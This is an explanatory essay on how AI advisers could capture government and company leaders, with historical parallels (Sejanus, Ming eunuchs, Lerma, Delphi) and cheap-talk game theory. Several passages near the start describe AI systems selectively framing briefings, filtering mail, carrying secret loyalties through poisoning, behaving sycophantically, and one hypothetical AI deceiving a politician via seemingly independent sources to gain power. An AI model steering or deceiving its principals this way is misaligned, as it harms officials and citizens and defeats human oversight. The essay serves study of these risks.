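# AI advisers and the capture of leaders, executives and officials

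## What does it mean for an adviser to capture a leader?

Heads of government, ministers and company directors have always relied on other people to read for them, sort their choices and write their speeches. AI systems now do part of that work. An adviser, whether a person or an AI system, supplies information, options, drafts or recommendations to a principal, the person with the authority to make the decision. Advisers seldom have authority of their own, but they can shape decisions because principals rarely have time to read the material behind the advice.

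### From question to signature

Suppose a transport minister has until Friday to decide whether to close an ageing road bridge for repairs. The file holds three inspection reports totalling some 400 pages, and she asks her department's AI system for a two-page summary. Two inspectors found ordinary wear. The third found cracks near a main bearing, which the summary mentions in one line. She asks what she could do, and the system lists three options: close the bridge, ban lorries, or keep it open and inspect it every month. It leaves out temporary steel props, which would let traffic run while crews worked. She leans towards monthly inspections and asks for a draft. The draft gives the bridge a 99.5% chance of standing through the year, which is the same as a 1 in 200 chance of collapse. Meanwhile, the third inspector has written to ask for ten minutes of her time. The same AI system sorts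 her mail and files his message under matters the summary already covers, and on Friday she signs the draft.

The AI system influenced the leader's decision, even though nothing she read was false and she made it herself. The system affected what she learned, which options she saw, how they were worded in the draft, and who else she heard from.

An adviser can steer what a leader learns without lying. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a paper on deception by language models (the systems behind chatbots), warns of a hypothetical case in which a government uses AI to analyse geopolitical data, and the system stresses some data points and plays down others until officials reach a conclusion fixed beforehand. Asking the system for its sources is only a partial remedy. Bryson (2026) points out in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* that the sources a chatbot names may not be the ones its answer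 came from. A reader can still check whether those sources support the answer, but this takes time.

An agenda setter decides which options the principal chooses among, and the minister's AI system became one without anybody appointing it. Framing means presenting the same facts in different words so that a different choice looks best. Agenda setting and framing work partly because neither looks like persuasion. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues review decades of research on the news media and note that direct persuasion has had modest effects, and that the media have had more influence through which issues they draw attention to and how they describe them.

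A gatekeeper controls which people and papers reach a leader. Chiefs of staff do this openly, while an AI system that sorts mail does it as a by-product. An AI system can also reduce a rival adviser's influence without shutting anyone out, as happens in the formal model in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026). The decision maker in the model combines recommendations by Bayesian updating, which here amounts to weighting each by how reliable she thinks it is. Suppose she trusts her own prior view and her human adviser equally, so that his advice counts for half. If she then adds an AI system that she rates twice as reliable as either, his share drops to a quarter. These numbers are invented, but his influence also falls in the model. The human adviser anticipates this and adjusts his recommendation to counteract the AI system's, so the AI also changes what the decision maker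 hears from people.

### What counts as capture

An adviser has captured a leader when the leader's decisions regularly serve the adviser's aims instead of the leader's own, without the leader's informed consent. A single successful deception doesn't count because it isn't regular. A leader who openly hands a class of decisions to her adviser, knowing what the adviser wants, has consented and so isn't captured. A minister who signs every draft her AI system produces may be getting good drafts, so a test for capture has to measure more than how often the adviser gets its way. An AI adviser's aims must include those that somebody else built into it, since a chatbot could serve a company or a foreign intelligence service without having any aims of its own.

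The definition is hard to apply when the adviser has helped to shape the principal's aims. After two years of daily conversation with an adviser, a principal may want different things, and her decisions will match her new aims. Whether she has been captured seems to depend on whether she would have agreed to the change had she seen it coming, which nobody can observe directly.

Unlike an official who has been bribed or blackmailed, a captured principal has nothing to confess, because as far as she can tell each decision was her own. A bribed official knows what he is selling and for how much, and a blackmailed one knows that he is acting against his own wishes. An investigator who looks for payments or threats in a case of capture will find neither.

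Development economists use "capture" in an older sense. In community-driven development, outside donors pay for public projects that villages choose and manage themselves. "Elite capture" occurs when prominent locals divert the money to their own ends. The World Bank's *CDD and Elite Capture* observes that elites often dominate these choices because they are better educated and have more time to give. *Monitoring Elite Capture in Community-Driven Development* (Platteau 2004) discusses how donors might watch for this. Here the elite captures a budget, and the villagers may know that the money is gone.

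A later model by Platteau and co-authors, published in the *Journal of Development Economics*, combines the two senses. The local elite acts as an adviser, proposing a project to a donor, the principal, who has only imperfect information about what the villagers need. Paradoxically, when the errors in the donor's information follow a normal distribution, better information about those needs is likely to increase capture. This result about village projects may not apply to ministries, but it is a reason to doubt that a better-informed principal is always safer.

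### Who gains, and when nobody does

Three parties might benefit when an AI adviser steers the person it advises: the company that developed the system or the body that operates it, an outsider who has tampered with it, and the AI system itself.

A developer can influence a leader through a model's default behaviour. The companies behind the leading models write documents, known as constitutions or model specs, that define what the model may do and which values it should follow. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that a government which buys such a model also takes on the developer's value judgements, and may not experience this as pressure. They expect the effect to be strongest where the buyer lacks the staff or the mandate to customise the system. The model is behaving as its developer intended, but in many cases this falls short of capture. If the developer publishes the document,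 a leader can read it and consent, and a default that reflects an honest attempt at balance need not serve the company. Capture would be much clearer if a system covertly and persistently slanted a minister's briefings on AI regulation towards its maker's commercial interest.

Outsiders would have to compromise the system first. A successful attacker could give a model a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent user. Fortune (2024) reported that adversaries could poison the generative AI models used by US intelligence agencies, for instance by planting material in the training data that alters later behaviour. Thousands of analysts across 18 agencies were by then using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of public and commercially available data. The CIA's chief technology officer would not name the companies whose models Osiris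 ran on.

The AI system itself could be the beneficiary only if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers and users did not intend. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines an argument already central to this worry, that a highly capable system with the wrong objectives would plausibly have an incentive to seek power over humans because power helps with nearly any objective. Becoming a trusted adviser to a head of government would be one way to get it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes "decision sabotage within major governments" among the pathways to harm that it assesses in a risk report. An earlier assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), put the overall risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions at "very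 low, but not fully negligible". That estimate covers only models in use in the summer of 2025 and is a developer's judgement of its own products, although METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent review alongside it.

Nobody has established a case in which a misaligned AI captured a leader. In one disputed case, President Trump reportedly used the chatbot Grok during a meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025 and asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Nicolás Maduro. An operation followed. In October 2026 two senior Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House to preserve its exchanges with chatbots as presidential records, but The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) found no evidence that Grok had determined the operation. Even if Grok's answer did matter, that would show only that a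 president had relied on a chatbot once. To establish capture by a misaligned AI, there would also have to be evidence of a pattern of such reliance and of an aim in the system that nobody had intended.

An adviser can also steer a leader without aiming to. In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. The account rests on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii had a chatbot examine intelligence on the ship's cargo, and it wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which officers treated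 like any other. Aircraft were already in the air when officials took a closer look and stopped the operation. The error entered where principals learn the facts, and the standard format removed the signs that might have made a reader suspicious. Smaller mistakes of this kind are common enough that Bhattacharya's *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (2026) collects five cases of governments embarrassed by material that AI systems had invented.

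Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with and praise its user at the expense of accuracy, is another kind of steering without a plan. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which the model framed its advice to favour what participants were already inclined to do, though there is very little evidence so far on how such advice affects decisions. The leader may even do the steering, by framing a question so that the AI lends its authority to the leader's own opinion. The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026) reports that President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea published an answer from Google's Gemini to support his side of a dispute over who may attend Cabinet meetings, and that the opposition lawmaker Na Kyung-won accused him of framing the question to get a favourable reply. His office said that he had only been checking legal facts.

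### How an AI adviser differs from a human one

A biased human adviser misleads the few people who listen to him, but one AI model can advise thousands of officials at once, each in a private conversation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that a newspaper's competitors can publicly criticize a slanted story, but because conversations with a model are private, its users have no comparable forum where they would notice that it has given them all the same slant.

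An AI that many people use also makes it harder for a leader to check one source against another. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on an online forum, describes a hypothetical politician whose AI system wants him to distrust a longtime human adviser. The system tells him to, his chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent, a think tank's report criticizes the adviser's record, and constituents send angry letters. When he asks for the evidence on the other side, he gets the weakest available. Six sources seem to confirm the story, but all of them trace back to the same AI. The essay makes strong assumptions, namely that AI systems outperform people at every job that can be done remotely, are trying hard to deceive, and face no safeguards. But agreement between sources can mislead even without those assumptions, whenever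 a minister, her staff and the people who write to her all use the same model and that model is wrong.

An AI adviser is also always available. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama has said he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about issues such as Medicare and Medicaid. A human expert on Medicare could rarely join him on those drives, and if one did, the senator would know who had sent them.

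Human advisers have careers, patrons and factions, and a principal who knows about these can discount their advice accordingly. An AI system has no visible career and isn't competing for the minister's job, so it looks neutral and may sometimes be more neutral, but the principal also has fewer clues to how its advice might be slanted. A committee can't question a model under oath or punish it for lying, as it can a human official, and a model has no reputation to lose. A model can give an explanation of its advice on request, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite growing evidence that such explanations may not match the process that generated the answer.

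Finally, an AI adviser can change overnight. On 29 September 2026 the US government launched a chatbot on its America.gov website that at first contradicted some of Trump's false claims, including that he won the 2020 election. Within days it had stopped answering certain political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Some suspected that the administration had interfered, but the cause remains unproven. This chatbot informs the public and does not advise a leader, but an operator could alter a ministry's system in the same way, for every official at once, without changing the name they see on the screen. Updates can also correct an AI adviser's faults in a way that isn't possible with a faction of courtiers. OpenAI partly corrected the sycophancy of its GPT-4o model by rolling back an update in April 2025.

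Democracies have survived slanted advice from human advisers, such as technical experts, who tend to overstate the dangers in their own field. But each expert reached only a handful of principals, who asked what the expert stood to gain, heard from people who disagreed, and still did most of the weighing themselves. A widely used AI system has no such limit on its reach. Principals can still choose how much of the weighing to hand over. The transport minister could have opened the third report or given the inspector his ten minutes, but the better the system's record, the less reason she will see to do either.

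## How did favourites, eunuchs and oracles gain power over rulers?

The transport minister's AI system sorted her mail, summarised her file and drafted her decision. Human advisers have used each of those jobs to gain power over rulers. Some were favourites, courtiers whose power rested on a ruler's personal trust rather than on an office or a following. Others were palace servants. A few rulers also consulted oracles and astrologers. The favourites and servants mostly worked for themselves, so they are the closest historical comparison to an AI system with its own aims. Oracles are a better comparison for an AI system whose operator has an interest in the answers, or one that an outsider has tampered with.

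### Sejanus and the emperor's letters

Lucius Aelius Sejanus commanded the praetorian guard, the bodyguard of the emperor Tiberius, who ruled Rome from AD 14 to 37. The guard's 10,000 or so men were the only significant military force in Italy. Yet Champlin (2012) points out in *Seianus Augustus* that Sejanus held no official power until the last year of his life, and that he wasn't even a senator. His influence came from Tiberius's trust and, later, from controlling access to him.

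In *The Annals*, the Roman historian Tacitus writes that Sejanus worried about the crowds of visitors who came to his house in Rome. He would lose influence if he turned them away, but letting them in would feed the suspicion that he was becoming too grand. He therefore encouraged the emperor Tiberius to live somewhere pleasant, far from the city. Sejanus would then control who saw the emperor, and because soldiers carried most of the letters, he would control the mail as well. He spoke to Tiberius only of the noise of the capital and the benefits of solitude. Tiberius left Rome in AD 26 and settled on Capri the following year.

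During Tiberius's journey south, rocks fell on a dinner party in a seaside cave, and soldiers found Sejanus shielding the emperor with his own body. From then on, according to *Tac. Ann. IV, 57-60* (translated by Church and Brodribb), Tiberius listened to him as a man who had no care for himself, although his advice was ruinous. Sejanus had proved that he would risk his life for the emperor, but that was weak evidence that his advice could be trusted on other matters, such as which of the emperor's relatives were plotting.

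By about AD 30, according to Cassius Dio's *Roman History, 58*, the emperor's companions were telling Sejanus everything Tiberius said or did, while nobody told Tiberius what Sejanus was doing. Romans began to treat Sejanus as the real emperor and Tiberius as "a kind of island potentate".

Tiberius regained power by finding channels of communication that Sejanus didn't control. The historian Josephus, writing some sixty years later, credits a letter that the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia sent to Capri with a trusted slave. According to Cassius Dio, Tiberius tested opinion in Rome by sending contradictory messages, saying that he was dying and then that he was well, and praising Sejanus and then denouncing him. When people began to avoid Sejanus, Tiberius concluded that his support was shallow. He secretly gave command of the guard to another officer, Macro, who arrived in Rome by night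 with a letter for the senate. Macro told Sejanus that it granted him new powers. The letter was long and rambling, and its last lines ordered Sejanus's arrest. He was dead by the evening of 18 October AD 31. Cassius Dio adds that Tiberius had kept ships ready in case the plan failed, and that crowds in the city killed people who had abused their influence with Sejanus.

### Red ink at the Ming court

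Sejanus controlled what reached the ruler. At the court of China's Ming dynasty (1368–1644), advisers also gained power over what the ruler sent back.

Officials wrote to the emperor in documents called memorials, and he was supposed to answer each one. The founder of the Ming dynasty abolished the post of chancellor in 1380 because he feared a rival, which left him to supervise the ministries himself. By one count he received 1,660 memorials in eight days in 1384, or more than 200 a day. His successors turned for help to the Grand Secretariat, a small group of literary advisers who ranked well below the ministers. The secretaries read each memorial and attached a slip with a suggested reply. The practice outlived the dynasty. *Imperial Rescript Draft YZ 4.8.25* (2021), an introduction to a document of 1726, shows that staff still had to recommend a response before a routine memorial could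 go to the throne.

The emperor made a reply official by writing it in red ink. In principle, this meant he made every decision, but even a diligent emperor copied out only a few replies a day, and palace eunuchs in an office called the Directorate of Ceremonial copied the rest. The secretaries understood the business but seldom saw the emperor, while the eunuchs saw him daily and could make replies official. Each group could obstruct the other, which gave the emperor some protection even when he read little.

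Wei Zhongxian was a eunuch who could barely read, but he was close to Madame Ke, the former wet nurse of the Tianqi Emperor, who came to the throne in 1620 at the age of fourteen. Wei obtained a senior post in the Directorate, where other eunuchs read the papers to him. According to a eunuch's memoir, he liked to bring up business while the emperor was absorbed in carpentry, and the emperor would tell him to deal with it. Wei then gained allies in the Grand Secretariat. One of them, Gu Bingqian, became its head and drafted the replies that dismissed Wei's opponents from the winter of 1624 to the autumn of 1626. The same faction now wrote the drafts and copied them in red, so the copying no longer served as a check on the drafting.

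In 1624 an official named Yang Lian sent the emperor a memorial accusing Wei of twenty-four crimes. The emperor had a eunuch read it aloud. The official history of the Ming, compiled under the next dynasty, says that the reader was an ally of Wei's and left out the most important passages. The emperor rebuked Yang, who died in prison the following year. The eunuch may have read the remaining passages accurately, just as the summary of the bridge inspections contained nothing false.

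Wei's power lasted only until the Tianqi Emperor died in September 1627, aged 21. The emperor's brother and successor owed Wei nothing. He let accusations against Wei come in, sent him away from the capital and then ordered his arrest. Wei hanged himself that December.

### Lerma, Olivares and the king's rooms

Francisco de Sandoval, whom Philip III of Spain made Duke of Lerma, gained power through the royal household and ran much of the government from Philip's accession in 1598. As head of the king's chamber he controlled who entered the private rooms, and as master of the horse he accompanied the king whenever he went out. He placed his wife, and later his sister, at the head of the queen's household. In 1601 he had the court moved from Madrid to Valladolid, which took Philip away from the Empress María, who was both his aunt and his grandmother and who distrusted Lerma. Lerma had already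 bought property in Valladolid, and he sold a palace there to the king.

Philip did much of this openly. In 1612 he instructed his councils to treat Lerma's orders as they would his own. Whether Lerma captured him therefore depends on how much the king knew about the duke's aims and especially his profits. Lerma fell in 1618, when rivals who included his own son, the Duke of Uceda, turned the king against him. He had become a cardinal as a precaution, which put him beyond the reach of ordinary courts, and he died in retirement in 1625. His assistant Rodrigo Calderón, who had no such protection, was executed in 1621.

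Gaspar de Guzmán, the Count-Duke of Olivares, held the same two household posts under Philip IV, but unlike Lerma, who had disliked paperwork, he was devoted to it. The royal councils sent the king written opinions, and Olivares read them, summarised them for the king and recommended replies. When a council resisted, he moved its business to a small committee he had chosen. He also urged the young king to read more of the papers himself, which suggests he was not simply trying to keep him ignorant. Philip became a hard-working monarch but still relied on Olivares for more than twenty years. Military setbacks and the revolts of Catalonia and Portugal in 1640 eventually made the minister too great a liability to keep, and Philip let him retire in January 1643.

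The two Spanish cases separate two uses of access that Sejanus and Wei combined. Lerma used his access to the king to benefit his family, while Olivares used his to pursue a political programme that his king may well have shared. The two arrangements looked alike from outside the palace because in both one man was always with the king.

### The president's speeches

Choi Soon-sil gained influence over President Park Geun-hye of South Korea without holding a government post. The two had been friends for decades before Park took office in 2013. Choi's father, the leader of a religious sect, had befriended Park in the 1970s after the murder of Park's mother. In October 2016 the broadcaster JTBC reported that it had obtained a tablet computer with some 200 files on it. They included 44 of Park's speeches and statements, which Choi had received before Park delivered them, among them a 2014 speech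 in Dresden on Korean unification. A president's speech commits the government, so whoever edits the final draft can alter policy by changing a phrase.

Park apologised the next day and said that Choi had helped her with wording during the campaign and for a while after she took office. But the Constitutional Court found that an aide had passed Choi speeches and official documents on appointments and the president's schedule, and that Choi had suggested changes and recommended people for government posts. It also found that large companies had paid about 77 billion won into two foundations that Choi effectively ran. The National Assembly impeached Park in December 2016, and the court unanimously removed her from office on 10 March 2017. Choi eventually received an 18-year sentence. Park also went to prison, and her successor pardoned her in 2021.

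It isn't clear that Choi captured Park. Park knew that Choi was editing her speeches, and the court held that Park had used her own powers to help Choi. Park said in her defence that she had believed the foundations served the public. If that was true, she consented to the editing without understanding what Choi wanted from it. The court put particular weight on the fact that Park had hidden Choi's role and denied it when suspicions arose, which had prevented the legislature and the press from acting as checks. Ministers and voters could weigh the advice of an official speechwriter, but they couldn't ask what Choi stood to gain when they didn't know she was involved.

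### Why a ruler may want the less able adviser

Wei could barely read, and historians have often called Lerma mediocre, yet their rulers could have hired almost anyone. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin offer a formal model in which choosing such men is rational.

In the model, a dictator hires a vizier, his chief minister, and an enemy may later try to recruit the vizier into a plot. Competence includes the ability to judge how strong the enemy is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one plot in four would succeed if the vizier joined it, and that the dictator executes a vizier who joins a plot that fails. A vizier who can't tell strong plots from weak ones faces a three-in-four chance of death if he joins, so he stays loyal. A vizier who can tell them apart is more useful to the dictator day to day, but he joins the quarter of plots that will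 succeed and reports the rest.

Rewards and threats have limited power to keep an able vizier loyal. The vizier knows that the dictator can break a promise of reward once the danger has passed. The dictator can carry out a threat only if he survives, so the threat can't deter a betrayal that is going to succeed. Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators give up competence for loyalty, and that weak and insecure dictators give up the most. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two called their model a "toy model" and compared it to the simplified atom of school physics, which conveys the idea but is poorly suited to precise forecasts.

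Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, derives a similar trade-off in a different way. In his model, a subordinate chooses how loyal to be, which affects the dictator's chance of survival. A capable subordinate has better prospects under the next ruler, so he has less reason to protect the present one. The political scientist Gehlbach and two colleagues are developing another model, in which the right-hand man can attempt a coup to replace the ruler. Eunuchs would clearly appeal to a ruler in that setting, since a eunuch couldn't found a dynasty.

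These models fit the history unevenly. Olivares was able and loyal, and by most accounts Sejanus was very capable. Loyalty in these models also doesn't guarantee safety from capture, because it means only that a vizier won't help to overthrow the ruler. He can still bend every appointment and letter towards his own ends, and he has good reason to keep his master on the throne while he does so. A ruler who screens his advisers only for the risk of a coup may end up with one like Wei Zhongxian. Economists study this danger in models of biased advice, where the adviser remains subordinate but wants a different outcome than the ruler does.

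An AI adviser strongly appeals to an insecure leader who suspects everyone around them, because it seems to avoid the trade-off between competence and loyalty. It may know more than any vizier, and it has no troops, no family and no prospects under the next government. These are reasons to think it won't join a palace plot, but whether it serves the leader depends on how its developer trained it and on who has tampered with it since.

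### Delphi and its customers

Long before computers, rulers could get advice from sources that seemed to have no ambitions of their own. The most famous such source in the Greek world was Delphi, where a priestess called the Pythia answered questions on behalf of the god Apollo.

Croesus, the king of Lydia in what is now western Turkey, tested his oracles before he trusted them. Herodotus, writing more than a century later, says that Croesus sent messengers to several oracles to ask, on the hundredth day after they left, what the king was doing at that moment. To make it hard to guess, he boiled a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze pot. Delphi answered correctly. Croesus sent the shrine an enormous quantity of gold and asked whether he should make war on Persia. The oracle replied that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked in the 540s BC, lost the war and brought down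 his own empire.

The test was sensible, but it failed because it didn't measure what Croesus needed to know. The question about the contents of a pot had one clear answer, which he could check at once. The question about Persia concerned the future, and the reply would have fitted either result, so Croesus gave it the meaning he hoped for. According to Herodotus, when he later complained, the Pythia replied that he should have asked which empire was meant.

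The story of Croesus and the oracle is probably too neat. Joseph Fontenrose catalogued more than 500 Delphic responses in *The Delphic Oracle* (1978) but accepted fewer than a hundred as historical, and most of those were plain answers about religious practice. The clever riddles are largely legend. The shrine also had an interest in explaining why Croesus, its most generous customer, had come to ruin, and Herodotus's version blames him. Like an oracle's keepers, an AI system's developer benefits when users believe that the fault lay in their question.

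Outsiders could also corrupt an oracle. Around 491 BC Cleomenes, one of Sparta's two kings, wanted to get rid of the other, Demaratus, and supported a claim that he wasn't the previous king's son. The Spartans referred the matter to Delphi. Herodotus says that Cleomenes had won over Cobon, an influential man there, who persuaded the Pythia Perialla to give the answer Cleomenes wanted. Sparta deposed Demaratus. When the scheme came to light, Cobon fled, Perialla lost her office, and Cleomenes left Sparta for a time out of fear. Investigating only the people around the Spartan assembly would have missed the corruption, because it was at Delphi, which the assembly regarded as neutral.

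In an earlier case in Herodotus, an exiled Athenian family, the Alcmaeonids, wanted Sparta to expel the tyrant who ruled Athens. The Athenians said that the family had bribed the Pythia to tell every Spartan who came to Delphi, on private business or public, that Sparta must free Athens. The Spartans took the repetition as a sign of the god's will and eventually sent an army. A Spartan who doubted the message could have asked others who had been to Delphi, but they would all have confirmed it.

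### An astrologer in San Francisco

The astrologer Joan Quigley influenced the timing of events in Ronald Reagan's White House. Nancy Reagan began to consult her regularly after a gunman wounded the president in March 1981. Quigley used his horoscope to work out favourable and unfavourable days, and Nancy Reagan passed them to the staff. The public learned of this in 1988 from the memoirs of Donald Regan, a former chief of staff. He wrote that an astrologer had cleared virtually every major move the Reagans made while he held the job, and that he had kept a calendar on his desk with good days in green, bad days in red and doubtful ones in yellow.

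The participants disagreed about how far this went. Quigley's book, *What Does Joan Say?* (1990), claimed influence over the timing of speeches, press conferences and flights, and even over Reagan's view of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Nancy Reagan insisted that the advice concerned scheduling and never policy, and that her husband knew about it. All three had reasons to slant their accounts, since Regan had lost his job after clashing with the First Lady, Quigley was selling a book about her own importance, and Nancy Reagan was protecting her husband's presidency. The influence on scheduling is the best-supported claim because it embarrassed nearly everyone involved.

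Even if Quigley influenced only the calendar, a schedule can affect substance. A postponed press conference leaves a rumour unanswered for a week, and an adviser who decides when a president may travel also has some say in whom he meets. But there is little sign that Quigley used this power to pursue a policy of her own. Nancy Reagan wanted her husband to stay alive, and the arrangement served that wish. It shows how much an adviser can influence a government without holding a post or meeting the staff, but it falls well short of capture.

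### When random advice is good advice

The sociologist Omar Khayyam Moore argued in *Divination: A New Perspective* (1957) that divination could be useful because it had no connection with the facts.

His example was the Naskapi, hunters in Labrador. When food was short, they held the shoulder blade of a caribou over hot coals and read the cracks and scorch marks as a map of where to hunt. Left to their own judgement, hunters tend to return to places where they did well before, and the animals learn to avoid those places. Following the bone took the hunters in directions that neither they nor the caribou could predict.

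The logic is that of a mixed strategy in game theory, where a player chooses at random so that an opponent can't exploit a pattern. Suppose hunters can go to a northern or a southern valley, and a hunt succeeds 60% of the time in the valley where the herd isn't expecting them and 10% of the time in the other. If they always go north, the herd soon learns to avoid the north, and their success rate falls to 10%. If they go north four days in five, the herd still avoids the north and they succeed 20% of the time (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%). If they choose by a fair coin, the herd has no pattern to learn and they succeed 35% of the time, which is more often than they would with any habit.

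Moore offered this as a possibility and had no counts of successful hunts to support it. Anthropologists have since doubted that hunters followed the bones as closely as the argument requires. Choosing at random also helps only when an opponent or a herd is learning from one's habits. Tossing a coin wouldn't help a minister decide whether to close a bridge, because a crack near the bearing doesn't respond to her habits.

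The benefit also depends on the hunters going where the cracks point. If a mark could mean either valley, somebody has to choose between them, and that person's habits and wishes again influence the decision. The interpreter then has more power than an ordinary adviser, because he can present his own preference as a message from the bone, which nobody can argue with. Quigley's charts had this weakness because she chose which features of a horoscope mattered. Irregular timing may well help to protect a president from assassins, but hers was only as unpredictable as her choices.

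Interpreters don't always do harm. When Persia invaded Greece in 480 BC, Delphi told the Athenians that a wooden wall would save them. Professional interpreters advised against fighting at sea. The politician Themistocles, who had called for a strong navy for years, argued that the wooden wall meant the fleet. The citizens preferred his reading, and the Greeks won at Salamis. The oracle gave his policy an authority it had lacked. Lee Jae Myung's critics said that Gemini's answer had done the same for his policy. Chatbots make it easy to find this kind of support because they choose their words partly at random, so a user can ask the same question five times and keep the reply that suits him.

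### Were the favourites really in charge?

Most of what survives about favourites comes from people who hated them, and blaming the adviser was often the only safe way to criticise the ruler. The Catalan rebels of 1640 shouted "long live the king" and "death to bad government", by which they meant Olivares. *The World of the Favourite* (1999), a collection of essays edited by J. H. Elliott and L. W. B. Brockliss, attributes the rise of the great favourites of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries partly to the growth of government. There was too much work for one monarch to manage, and kings needed someone to run the government, distribute rewards and take the blame. On this view, many favourites were tools that a king could use to pursue an unpopular policy and then sacrifice when it failed.

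The story of Sejanus's power over Tiberius looks weaker in this light. Champlin describes the ancient accounts as thoroughly distorted by their writers' knowledge of Sejanus's fall, and he accepts Ronald Syme's verdict that the only plot anyone can safely assume is the one Tiberius carried out against Sejanus. If Cassius Dio is right, Tiberius was heaping honours on Sejanus while planning to kill him, so by the end the emperor was deceiving his minister. Wei Zhongxian's reputation owes much to friends of the men he had killed. He may have deserved it, but those friends had little interest in asking how much the young emperor understood or approved.

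One way to test a claim of capture is to see what the ruler did after the adviser had gone. Tacitus had followed most historians in believing that Sejanus talked Tiberius into leaving Rome, but the emperor stayed away for six more years after Sejanus's death, which made Tacitus suspect that Tiberius himself had wanted to leave. Philip IV likewise kept up the war with France for sixteen years after he parted with Olivares. The test isn't decisive, because a ruler may have absorbed an adviser's aims, or may be unable to reverse a war that he regrets. Still, it counts against the simplest version of each story, in which a scheming adviser controls a passive ruler.

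A ruler can use a favourite to deflect blame and still depend on him for information. Philip III may have been glad to let Lerma take the blame for bad policies while having no idea how much the duke was making from property in Valladolid. The historians are cautious mainly about who set the broad direction of policy. The evidence that men such as Lerma and Wei controlled appointments, documents and access to the ruler is stronger, because it includes orders, offices and drafts as well as gossip.

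The record has another bias that careful reading cannot remove. We know about these cases because something went wrong. A senate heard a letter, a new emperor invited accusations, a broadcaster obtained a tablet, and a dismissed chief of staff wrote a book. An adviser who quietly steered a ruler until both of them died would have left papers that look like a trusted minister's, and one who tried and failed would have left almost nothing. We can therefore learn from the histories how capture works, but not how common it is. They also make capture look more fragile than it may be, since a favourite who never lost influence would seldom appear in a list of notorious favourites. After Olivares fell, Philip IV announced that he would govern by himself, but he was soon relying on Olivares's nephew, Luis de Haro. Haro, who is now little remembered, was discreet, avoided grand titles and stayed at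 the king's side until his own death in 1661.

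## What does theory say about advice from a biased expert?

Economists who model advice usually start by assuming that the principal knows exactly how her adviser's wishes differ from her own. Even then, she can't get him to tell her everything he knows. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which studies cheap talk, meaning advice that is free to give and that the principal can't verify.

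### Why a biased adviser has to be vague

Suppose a transport minister is setting next year's budget for bridge repairs. The right sum is equally likely to be anything from nothing to £1 billion. Her adviser has read the inspection reports and knows the right sum, but he wants her to spend £50 million more, perhaps because his department grows with the budget. His bias, which economists write as b, is 0.05 on a scale where £1 billion is 1. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the budget she sets and the one that person wants, so a miss of £200 million is four times as bad as a miss of £100 million.

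She can't rely on his exact figures, even if she subtracts £50 million to correct for his bias, because he can raise his figure by whatever she subtracts. Suppose the right sum is £400 million. If she took his figures at face value, he would say £450 million. Once she started subtracting £50 million, he would say £500 million.

Vaguer statements can be credible. Suppose the adviser says only that the need is low, medium or high, and the minister sets the budget at the midpoint of the range each word covers. Calling a low need "medium" would now raise the budget by far more than £50 million, which is more than the adviser wants. The temptation to lie is strongest near the borders between ranges. The words are credible only if an adviser who finds that the right sum lies exactly on a border is indifferent between the two words. The sum he wants must therefore lie halfway between the two budgets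 they would produce.

In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, Wolitzky (2024) derives a rule for the cut-offs from this condition. For three neighbouring cut-offs x, y and z, the minister's two budgets are (x + y)/2 and (y + z)/2, and an adviser at y wants y + b. Placing y + b halfway between the budgets gives z − y = (y − x) + 4b, so each range must be 4b wider than the one below it.

With b at 0.05, each range is 0.2 wider than the last. The widths of three ranges must add up to 1, so they are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, and the cut-offs fall at 0.133 and 0.467. A fourth message is impossible because four such ranges would have a total width of more than 1.2. The minister spends £67 million when she hears "low", £300 million for "medium" and £733 million for "high". At the first cut-off, where the right sum is £133 million, the adviser wants £183 million, which is £117 million from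 both the "low" and "medium" budgets.

The average squared error within a range of width w is w²/12. Averaging this over the three ranges, weighted by their widths, gives the minister an expected loss of about 0.0159. With no advice she would set the budget at £500 million, and her expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.0833. The square roots of these losses give her typical error in money, which advice cuts from about £289 million to £126 million.

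The more biased the adviser is, the fewer distinct messages he can credibly send. Two ranges of widths w and w + 4b can add up to 1 only if b is below 0.25. Once the adviser wants £250 million too much, no set of messages gives him a reason to be honest, so she should ignore him.

Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of the game takes this form. In an equilibrium, neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, and the theorem stands. The game always has an equilibrium in which the minister ignores everything she hears and the adviser has no reason to say anything useful.

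An adviser who wants more money is most informative when he says that little is needed, because the ranges are wider for larger amounts. The vagueness also hurts the adviser, whose expected loss would fall from 0.0184 to 0.0025 if the minister could believe exact figures. A mildly biased adviser would therefore gain from being able to prove his honesty.

### When the principal does better by giving up the decision

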